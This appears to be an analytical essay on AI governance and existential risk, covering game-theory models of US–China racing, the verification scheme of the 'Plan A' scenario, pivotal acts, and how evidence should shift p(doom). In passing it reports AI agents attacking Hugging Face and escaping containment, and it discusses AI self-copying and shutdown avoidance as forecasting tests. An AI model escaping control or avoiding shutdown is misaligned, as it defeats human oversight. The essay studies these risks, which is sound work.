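| US–China dialogue | No | Nobody | No; the two governments exchange information |
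| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Partly; the Commission can order a model off the European market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The state's attorney general | No; companies publish safety plans and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The state's attorney general | No; its duties are similar to California's |

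The European law is the strongest of these. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But the law would not cover a dangerous model that a company trained in Texas and never offered to Europeans. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any sale, and a superintelligence might do its damage at the same stage. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies that raise billions.

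None of the six measures can make a developer stop training a more powerful system on the grounds that it might be misaligned, so pessimists have been right so far about capability restraint. They have been less right about attention to the risk, since most of these measures did not exist in 2023. Reports and audits can also give officials the evidence they would need to justify a stricter rule.

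Diplomacy has moved at a similar pace. The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* by Bill, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism. Six months later their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. By September 2026 the fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange to follow by November. Bill wants senior officials to meet quarterly but doubts that the politics will allow it. Even his proposal addresses only dangers that threaten both countries, such as accidental nuclear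 escalation, and not the competition over AI itself.

### Why rivals race, and what verification would change

A small model with invented numbers shows why two countries might race even if both would prefer to slow down. Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth 2, developing it slowly together is worth 7 to each, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If one country races alone, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If both race, they have less time for safety, so the chance rises to 20 percent, and each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for each country, with America's first.

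| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 7, 7 | 1.8, 9 |
| **America races** | 9, 1.8 | 4.8, 4.8 |

America does better by racing whatever China does. If China holds back, racing gives America a payoff of 9 instead of 7, and if China races, racing gives America 4.8 instead of 1.8. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 4.8, although both could have had 7 by holding back. This can happen without either government being stupid or wicked.

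The result depends on how dangerous the two governments think the race is. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent if one races and 60 percent if both do. Racing alone is then worth 6 and holding back together is worth 7, so each would hold back if it were sure the other would. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets only 1.2, and it would get 2.4 by racing too, so suspicion alone can start a race. If both were certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither could gain anything by building it.

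A pessimist who expects a race must also expect leaders to remain unconvinced by the technical premise. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo reports Richard Ngo's criticism that talk of a race with China spreads a harmful idea. Ngo thinks it is hardly a race if whoever finishes first loses control of the AI. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right, but his own group chose to address policymakers in the terms they already use.

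Verification changes the first table by making it harder to race alone. If the two countries agree to hold back and one cheats, the other may notice in time to start racing too. A cheat who is caught early receives 4.8 instead of 9. With these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of early detection is above about 48 percent, so inspectors can miss some cheating as long as they catch enough of it early.

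### Plan A as a test of feasibility

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed attempt to design such a deal. In the scenario, America and China sign the deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the deal could work between governments that expect each other to cheat.

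The two governments would begin by taking joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. Next they would find the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Each government would then move its chips to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, but Alexander says it could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

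Under the deal, data centres used to answer customers' questions would stay private, but the connections between their chips would be too slow for efficient training. Data centres used for research would publish everything they do. Kokotajlo thinks this openness would help outside scientists find faults and let companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or government could control the technology.

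A government could still hide the remaining 1.5 percent of chips and train a secret AI on them. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to become dangerous, which is one reason the plan aims for superintelligence in 2040 and not much later. Another reason is that arms agreements tend to decay. Alexander cites the last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

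China might well accept the deal. Kokotajlo estimates that American companies lead by about six months, so an enforced tie would suit China. In the first table, a country certain to lose the race would get 1.6 from racing and 7 from the deal, while a country certain to win would get 8 from racing, slightly more than from the deal. By this reckoning America is harder to persuade, and Trump's remark about winning AI suggests the same. The deal would be the better choice for him only if he believed that racing carried at least a 30 percent chance of catastrophe.

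Readers of Plan A have objected that America or China would never agree to it, and that its politics are naive. One doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, as the scenario imagines. Zvi answers the claim that either government would refuse with "Not with that attitude" and asks for a better plan. Another reader, Marius Hobbhahn, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this was because of the problem itself, and that Plan A was the best attempt at it so far.

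### What chance the authors give it

The scenario puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said that the attack on Hugging Face led Kokotajlo to raise his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the chance of an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent. The race lost ten points and Plan A gained only three, so the other seven must have gone to other responses, such as slowing down briefly while staying ahead of China, sabotaging Chinese projects, or shutting AI development down. These changes suggest that a shock can make governments more likely to act without making them much more likely to cooperate.

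Kokotajlo has changed his advice more than his estimate. In the scenario, little of importance happens before the deal with China. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, because voters already want that and because a government that has limited its own industry can more credibly invite a rival to do the same. Chinese progress also relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones. One measure he favours would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20 percent for research, which, unlike the state laws and the White House accord, would restrain capabilities. The AI Futures Project published proposals for domestic regulation on 5 August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the accord.

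Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, so an 18 percent chance of adopting it gives humanity about a 15 percent chance of surviving by this route alone. Anyone who accepts both estimates must put p(doom) at 85 percent or less. To stay above 90 percent while agreeing with him about the risk under the plan, a pessimist has to give Plan A less than about a 12 percent chance of adoption, which is well inside the authors' range. They therefore disagree partly about whether one political event has a 5 percent or an 18 percent chance, which nobody can reliably measure.

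Soares would reject the figure for the risk. He calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts the plan would work as written, because people using AIs to study alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He has some hope that the attempt would produce evidence frightening enough to make leaders switch to a complete shutdown, which he thinks "has a shot". This is more hopeful about governments than his comments on the pandemic would suggest.

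### Would the deal hold?

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* accepts that the world will need to slow AI down at some point but argues that Plan A, a deal to do so, could be dangerously unstable. Plan A holds back new software while letting the number of chips grow. The world's computing power would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, a race would start with far more computing power available.

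According to Forethought, the plan estimates that ten times more computing power makes AI's self-improvement about five times faster. At that rate, a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo's guess was lower, at three times faster for each tenfold increase. The same process would then take about 40 days in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. Either way, inspectors who need a few days to confirm a violation might be too late.

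Plan A addresses this problem with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. New data centres would contain switches that let either government destroy them if the deal broke down. As a cruder guarantee, America would build its data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo hopes that destroying the new data centres would return the world to roughly the computing power it had when the deal began, with less risk of war than a missile attack.

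Forethought doubts that anyone could detect cheating and destroy the chips quickly enough, especially if the cheat had millions of expert AIs searching for weaknesses in the inspection system. It doubts even more that a government would give the order. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of losing its own cities keeps each side from attacking. Here, fear of its own losses would discourage the victim from punishing a cheat, since both countries would lose their data centres and, by the late 2030s, most of their factories and robots. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy. It suggests that the two countries could let highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, but that may not reassure people worried about losing control of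 AI.

Inspectors can make cheating more likely to be noticed, but the deal also depends on the cheated government responding. If both governments expect the victim to hesitate, the payoff from cheating is almost as high as it would be without inspections.

How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Forethought points out that if AI is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster explosion can hardly make things worse. If the risk is only 10 percent, perhaps because a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed. The objection should therefore worry people who think the risk is moderate more than those who think doom is nearly certain.

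Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. It admits that this has drawbacks. Very large models that reason in readable language are probably safer than smaller models that reason in a form people cannot follow, and secret projects can steal software more easily than chips. Its main argument is that limiting chips first is easier to reverse. Governments could build more later, whereas if they built the chips first, they would have to destroy hugely valuable data centres to change course.

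A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement shared Yudkowsky's worry that better software could let a dangerous AI run on much less hardware, and pointed out that under Plan A researchers would publish the methods for doing this. He wanted to restrict the sharing of these methods and to place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant answered that both governments would then know the methods and could each use them in secret, so the deal would survive only if each was convinced enough of the danger to refuse to build such an AI even when nobody could catch it.

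## Does expecting failure help to bring it about?

The inadequacy premise may be partly self-fulfilling, because people who expect governments and rival companies to fail may act in ways that make failure more likely. A developer who thinks nobody can stop the race to superhuman AI has a reason to join it, if only to keep a less careful rival from winning. Other developers then hurry to keep up, and the race seems to prove that cooperation was never possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument's central claim, that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

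### How much trust cooperation needs

Game theorists illustrate the problem with a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which feeds both of them well. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a hare gets nothing. Each hunter should therefore wait for the stag only if he is confident enough that his partner will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

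Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence is a stag hunt. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower any other state, even one with nuclear weapons. A machine that powerful would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a rival who saw it coming might attack the data centres before it was finished. Governments that care most about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds it, and should race only if they believe others will.

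The race model in the previous section is a stag hunt if both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent when one country races and 60 percent when both do. The table gives America's payoffs, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 7 | 1.2 |
| **America races** | 6 | 2.4 |

Let *p* be the probability, in America's view, that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 7*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*) to America, and racing is worth 6*p* + 2.4(1 − *p*). America does better by holding back only if *p* is above about 55 percent. If each country thinks the other is 60 percent likely to hold back, both hold back and get 7 each. At 50 percent, both race and get 2.4 each.

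More rivals make this harder. If America had five rivals that decided independently, and any one of them could start the race, it would need to think each was about 89 percent likely to hold back.

The trust needed also depends on how dangerous the players think the race is. The other payoffs in this table stay the same.

| Chance of catastrophe if one races | If both race | Trust needed to hold back |
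|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | No amount is enough |
| 40% | 60% | 55% |
| 60% | 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 95% | 2% |

The two premises of the case for near-certain doom therefore have opposite effects on anyone who believes them. A government convinced that alignment is very hard needs little trust in its rivals to hold back, but one convinced only that its rivals will never cooperate has every reason to race.

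*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of two countries, in which one may be ahead and neither knows whether superintelligence is possible. If both fear a loss of control enough, both pause. If they fear it somewhat less, they may be in the paper's "Trust" world, where each will pause if it expects the other to. If they fear it less still, a race is the only stable outcome, especially when they are evenly matched. A pessimistic forecast about other countries does harm only in the Trust world, because elsewhere how much the countries fear catastrophe already determines whether they pause or race. Trump said in September 2026 that the dangers will never happen, and a president who believes that would probably race even if he trusted China completely.

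The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. The paper argues that perceived danger is rising and a pause is becoming more realistic, but it relies mainly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what presidents believe.

Companies and governments can also change which game they are playing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish cheating, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Cooperation is easier to achieve in a stag hunt, and trust between companies helps them achieve it.

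### Distrust in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from OpenAI's founders. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world.

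Altman used a version of the inadequacy premise as a reason to build AI. He also promised that the project would support all regulation, but a month later he suggested waiting until the project was under way before releasing a letter about regulation.

Musk told a similar story in court on 28 April 2026. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and OpenAI's lawyer put the lawsuit down to "sour grapes", so his testimony alone would be weak evidence. But his emails from the time support the part about Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news.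 In the same message he told Greg Brockman, another founder, to offer recruits more money, so his fear of a rival was already making him spend more to beat it.

The founders soon distrusted one another as well. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. But they also feared that the company structure Musk wanted would give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk left early the next year and later founded xAI.

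In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he proposed a massive data centre and 900 employees by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He may have been sincere, but rivals could see the hiring and the computers more easily than his intentions.

Distrust also helped create Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima reports that in 2017 an adviser hired by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that the company coordinate the other AI developers and eventually help arrange an international agreement. His colleague Brockman saw in this a way to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason and considered quitting, and the two men trusted each other less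 afterward.

Amodei left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen others. In a June 2026 interview reported by Business Today (2026), he said it was pointless to argue with people whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust. The quarrel was partly about safety, but the Journal's account also describes years of fighting over promotions, public credit and who could work on language models. Some of the founders might therefore have split up even if they had agreed about the danger.

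Anthropic then came under the pressures its founders had hoped to escape. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profit. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause that same month.

The documents are good evidence that distrust brought new companies into the race, but not that trust would have prevented the race, since Google was already building AI. Distrust may also have done some good, because Anthropic later got the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and a race between Google and less careful companies might have been worse. But if all the founders had believed others could act responsibly, there would probably have been fewer well-funded competitors by the time anyone proposed slowing down.

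### The case against a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", in which a careful developer uses its AI to stop everyone else, also rests on the expectation that nobody else will act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that merely planning such an act does harm. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first company with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down the others, such as by hacking their computers or destroying their hardware with tiny robots.

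Critch expects a company with this plan to attract people comfortable treating the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and its own staff would start to suspect one another. Rivals would learn of the plan as employees changed jobs, and fear for their property and even their safety would give them a reason to finish first. If the company built an AGI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the company down, and in their haste they could make rash decisions that increased the danger.

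Critch also thinks the argument for the plan has a gap. He accepts that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone and that somebody must prevent other projects from building one, but it doesn't follow that the first company to build AGI must do this itself. Long before it has an AGI, the company will probably have systems that can do surprising things, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Critch even supports developing ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies aren't the ones planning to use them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he recommends a "pivotal process" in which many people and institutions share the work.

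One commenter replied that people who consider pivotal acts know about the alternative but doubt that it exists in practice. In the commenter's view, telling a worried researcher that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if she can't make the United Nations care. The commenter agreed with Critch about the harm and thought that most people who expected to persuade global institutions would oppose pivotal acts too. Another commenter described a trade-off between political and technical ability, ranging from a group that could persuade every government and so would not need a powerful AI, to one that could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement without needing any government.

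The dispute therefore depends on the inadequacy premise, and events since 2022 partly favour Critch. American officials began to control access to Anthropic's Mythos model after its hacking ability alarmed them, and Critch had expected demonstrations to work in much this way. But officials have not used such powers to stop anyone from training a more dangerous system, which is the purpose of a pivotal act.

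### MIRI turns to governments

Pessimism can also lead people to seek cooperation. When Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed it would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute was working on alignment. In December 2020 Soares reported that MIRI's latest research programme had "largely failed".

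*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains why the institute made policy and public communication its priorities. A worldwide halt had always seemed so difficult that MIRI had put more hope in a solution that used AI, even though alignment research was going badly. In 2023, it found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a moratorium was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. That same year, majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking attendees for their p(doom).

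MIRI's experience is some of the clearest evidence that expecting failure can help bring it about. MIRI had spent most of its effort on research and on technical audiences, partly because it expected so little of governments. It therefore learned little about how officials would respond to a direct appeal, and when it made one, they responded better than it had expected. An earlier appeal might still have failed, because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made AI much easier to take seriously.

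The change of strategy could do similar harm. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. A dissenting staff member expected influencing AI companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) sets out the aim of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since drafted a treaty for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, America and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times that many. Runs above 10²² would need permission and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced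 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up, so the rest of the world would have to join.

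The draft treaty is designed to let countries cooperate even though they distrust each other. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips, and America and China could each use their own intelligence services to check compliance. In the stag hunt, inspections not only make cheating less attractive but also give each side better grounds to expect restraint from the other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead and many benefits of AI.

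Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain can consistently campaign for a treaty, because even a small chance of survival can be worth pursuing. MIRI says in its update that policy work seems "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan it knows of seems even less likely to. Suppose a campaign raised humanity's chance of survival from 4 to 6 percent. With eight billion people alive, that would save 160 million lives in expectation, and a pessimist could support the campaign while still having a p(doom) of 94 percent. She would have to give up near-certainty only if she came to think the treaty had more than a 10 percent chance of saving everyone.

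Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the treaty. Governments therefore don't have to believe in near-certain doom to accept the argument, which makes the treaty easier for less pessimistic people to support.

### Forecasting people who are listening

The harm a belief does is not evidence that it is false. A doctor who tells a patient that his illness is incurable may make him give up, but the diagnosis may still be correct. Likewise, saying that institutions are unable to stop AI could discourage reformers and still be true. The technical premise is like the diagnosis, since expecting alignment to be hard won't make it harder unless it leads people to stop working on it.

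Forecasts about governments and companies are different, because the people in them can respond to the forecast. In the stag hunt with a 55 percent threshold, a forecast that both countries will race comes true if both believe it, and so does a forecast that both will hold back. If they race, the pessimist has predicted their behavior correctly but has not shown that cooperation was impossible. Altman's 2015 email has the same weakness, because he correctly predicted that companies would go on developing AI and then founded one of them.

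To be consistent, a p(doom) estimate has to include the effect of publishing it. That effect may be small, since few officials have heard the argument for near-certain doom, and investors have much stronger reasons to race than anything a pessimist tells them. Publishing the estimate could lower the risk, because people who hear that superintelligence would kill everyone have a reason to hold back. It could also raise the risk by telling people that nobody will stop superintelligence, which gives them a reason to race or give up.

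A pessimist who expects governments to fail whatever anyone tells them is also claiming that warnings will not change what governments do. In 2023 governments paid more attention to AI risk than MIRI had expected, which suggests that warnings can at least change what they pay attention to. Their actions fit the pessimist's claim better, because no government has yet stopped a company from training a more powerful system for fear that it would be misaligned.

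## What evidence should change the estimate, and by how much?

A government might still stop a company from training a system because it fears the system would be misaligned. Most people would think better of governments if that happened, but few pessimists or optimists have said how much it would change their p(doom). Working this out beforehand makes it harder to explain the event away.

How much an event should change the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the event's probability if the world is competent divided by its probability if the world is not. Suppose a competent world would stop a dangerous training run by a certain date 40 percent of the time, and an incompetent world 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and anyone who sees the run stopped by that date should multiply their odds that the world is competent by 4.

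The two-world model with five gates turns this into a change in p(doom), here the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. A competent world passes each gate 90 percent of the time and an incompetent one 40 percent of the time. A pessimist who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the world is competent has odds of 1 to 9. If a government stops the training run, her odds become 4 to 9, or about a 31 percent chance of competence.

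| What she observes | Chance that the world is competent | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 93% |
| One event with a ratio of 4 | 31% | 81% |
| Two such events, independent | 64% | 62% |
| Three such events, independent | 88% | 48% |
| One ambiguous event with a ratio of 1.25 | 12% | 92% |
| Five ambiguous events, independent | 25% | 84% |
| The deadline passes and no government has stopped a training run | 7% | 95% |

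Any event with a ratio above about 1.65 would bring this pessimist's p(doom) below 90 percent. Someone who starts with a 1 percent chance of competence has a p(doom) of 98 percent, and even two independent events, each with a ratio of 4, would only lower it to 91 percent. But no evidence about competence could take either of them below 41 percent, because even a competent world has a 41 percent chance of failing at least one of the five gates.

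The last row follows from the first two. If a halt would lower her estimate by 12 points, the absence of a halt by the deadline must raise it, but only by about 2 points because she didn't expect a halt. A pessimist who would not change her estimate in either case treats halts as irrelevant to competence.

### Weak evidence and shared causes

Most real events are ambiguous. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of a deal like Plan A from 15 to 18 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.24. About six independent events that weak would match one with a ratio of 4.

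Reactions to the same incident are not independent evidence. In the months after the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, and six companies signed the White House accord. They were all responding to mostly the same news, and to one another. Suppose the first reaction has a ratio of 4, and a similar one then follows 90 percent of the time in a competent world and 75 percent of the time in an incompetent one. The second reaction then has a ratio of only 1.2. Together they lower the pessimist's p(doom) to 79 percent, whereas two independent reactions would have lowered it to 62 percent. Responses to different incidents, in different countries, or under different leaders would be better evidence.

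A halt can also be evidence about the technology. If a company stops training because its model keeps deceiving the staff, observers should think better of the company but be less optimistic about alignment. The two changes partly cancel out, and p(doom) could even rise.

### What people have said would change their minds

Soares acknowledged that a rapid improvement in humanity's competence about AGI would defeat his argument. He didn't say how much improvement would be needed or by when, so nobody can tell whether the events of 2026 were a small step towards that improvement.

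In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked concerned and sceptical forecasters to find questions, mostly to be answered by 2030, that would change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theory seldom persuaded the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would change their minds. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Sceptics who gave that answer in 2023 should now say how close the agents that broke into Hugging Face came to such a demonstration.

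On average, the forecasters expected the answer to even this question to narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, and the sceptics' mostly about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues list expectations about society's response among the four main sources of disagreement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said the reason was growing attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. So worried people do sometimes revise their estimates when institutions act in ways they didn't expect. But that group started at a median of 25 percent, and someone at 99 percent might be harder to move.

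Forecasters can also publish two estimates for each event, one if it happens and one if it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a person whose estimate of 25 percent would fall to 6.2 percent if a certain event happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it did not. The fall implies a likelihood ratio of about 5. On Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), for each of four events, members of the public forecast the chance that AI reduces the human population below 5,000 before 2100 if the event happens and if it does not.

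### Tests with dates

The thresholds in this table are slightly above what governments and companies had done by late 2026, so crossing one would be new evidence. The percentages are illustrative guesses, and readers can substitute their own. The percentages for the accident and the legal breach are conditional on that event having happened.

| Result | What it would show | Chance if pessimists are right about institutions | Chance if optimists are right |
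|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029, a government stops a leading company's training run for six months over the risk of misalignment | A state can restrain its own industry at real cost | 5% | 30% |
| By the end of 2030, American and Chinese inspectors check each other's largest training runs while these are under way | Rivals will give up some secrecy for safety | 3% | 15% |
| By the end of 2028, a leading company halts its main training run for three months because of its own tests, with no outside harm to react to | A company can act before an accident | 8% | 32% |
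| By the end of 2028, a regulator keeps a leading model off a major market for three months over safety, against the company's objections | Officials can overrule the industry's experts | 15% | 45% |
| By the end of 2028, a company keeps a costly written safety limit for six months after a rival overtakes it | Promises can survive competition | 10% | 40% |
| An AI accident kills at least 100 people, and 18 months later no country with a leading developer has passed a binding limit on training | Governments waste warning shots | 70% | 20% |
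| By the end of 2027, AI agents escape through a gap that the same company said it had closed | Companies do not learn from accidents | 60% | 20% |
| By the end of 2028, a regulator finds a serious breach of the EU AI Act or New York's RAISE Act and imposes no penalty | Binding rules do not bind in practice | 60% | 20% |

The first five results should make pessimists more optimistic, with likelihood ratios between 3 and 6, and the last three should make optimists more pessimistic. For example, an optimist who is 80 percent sure that the world is competent should be only 53 percent sure after governments ignore a deadly accident.

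Some events of 2026 resembled the evidence that would change the estimate but did not match it. OpenAI's longest training pause lasted about two weeks and followed an attack, so it falls well short of a three-month halt before any harm. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before competition had tested that pledge, which is mild evidence for the pessimists.

The inspections have to take place during training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Smaller steps would be weaker evidence. *23 low-regret recommendations*, from the think tank IFP, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Joint technical trials would be welcome, but they can begin long before governments are ready to sign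 anything. Scientists from rival countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests.

### Can anything refute the premise?

No single event can refute the inadequacy premise, because even a badly run world sometimes does the right thing. People who hold it can still make it testable by saying in advance which results would count against it, and how much.

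A six-month halt could be much more likely in a world that would later agree to a longer one, so it could count against pessimism even if alignment needs decades and six months would save nobody. A pessimist who thinks the short halt is equally likely whether or not the world would later agree to a longer one can't treat the absence of halts so far as evidence for her view.

Failure can be strong evidence even when success is weak evidence. Suppose a highly competent world would pass an easy test 99 percent of the time and any other world 60 percent of the time. Passing favours high competence by a ratio of only 1.65 to 1, while failing counts against it by 40 to 1. But a pessimist can learn much from a failure only if she expected the world to pass.

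Soares uses a real case, gain-of-function research. If the lack of a worldwide ban counted against governments, the American funding ban of July 2026 should count at least slightly in their favour. Soares could have shown that he applied the same standard to both outcomes if he had said in 2022 how much a partial ban would matter.

A pessimist can also accept that the world is competent and decide that the gates are harder than she thought. If even a competent world has only a 60 percent chance of passing each of the five gates, someone certain that the world is competent should still put p(doom) at 92 percent. This is coherent, but her estimate no longer depends on the inadequacy premise, so evidence of institutional competence or failure should barely change it. She would need to say so before evidence of competence arrives, because otherwise nobody can tell whether she has discovered a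 technical difficulty or is protecting her conclusion.

Optimists can similarly protect their view by describing each failure as a lesson. Someone who expects companies to learn should predict that they will repeat the same mistake less often and detect it sooner. OpenAI's record in 2026 partly fits that prediction. The company detected the September lapse much faster than the July attack, but then failed to stop the run promptly. An optimist should also say how much learning would be enough. If a company's agents escaped 100 times a year and the company halved that rate annually, there would still be about three escapes a year after five years.

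### Could AI make institutions more competent?

Past failures are a poor guide if AI changes how well institutions work. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith worries that each new AI system will help build a more capable one, making progress very fast. If safety research still depends on human labour, it will probably fall behind. He therefore wants developers to direct as much safe AI labour as they can towards making AI safer, evaluating risks and restraining development. Success would let people safely use more capable systems, which could then do more of the same work.

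Carlsmith thinks the best time for this may be a "sweet spot", in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. If governments and companies can slow development only for a limited time, he suggests using much of that time in the sweet spot, when AI could do a great deal of useful work. But he also sees reasons to slow down earlier. Doing so might give people practice and make a later slowdown easier, and developers who race towards dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment invite scepticism.

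AI systems might help with some of Yudkowsky's causes of inadequacy more than others. One cause is that officials cannot tell which expert to believe. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that an AI forecaster with a strong record could give rivals a shared view of what is coming. Forecasting is a promising use because anyone can score the predictions once the outcomes are known. But an AI that predicts next year's elections or chip sales well may not be good at predicting whether an AI would seize power, because there are no past results to score it on.

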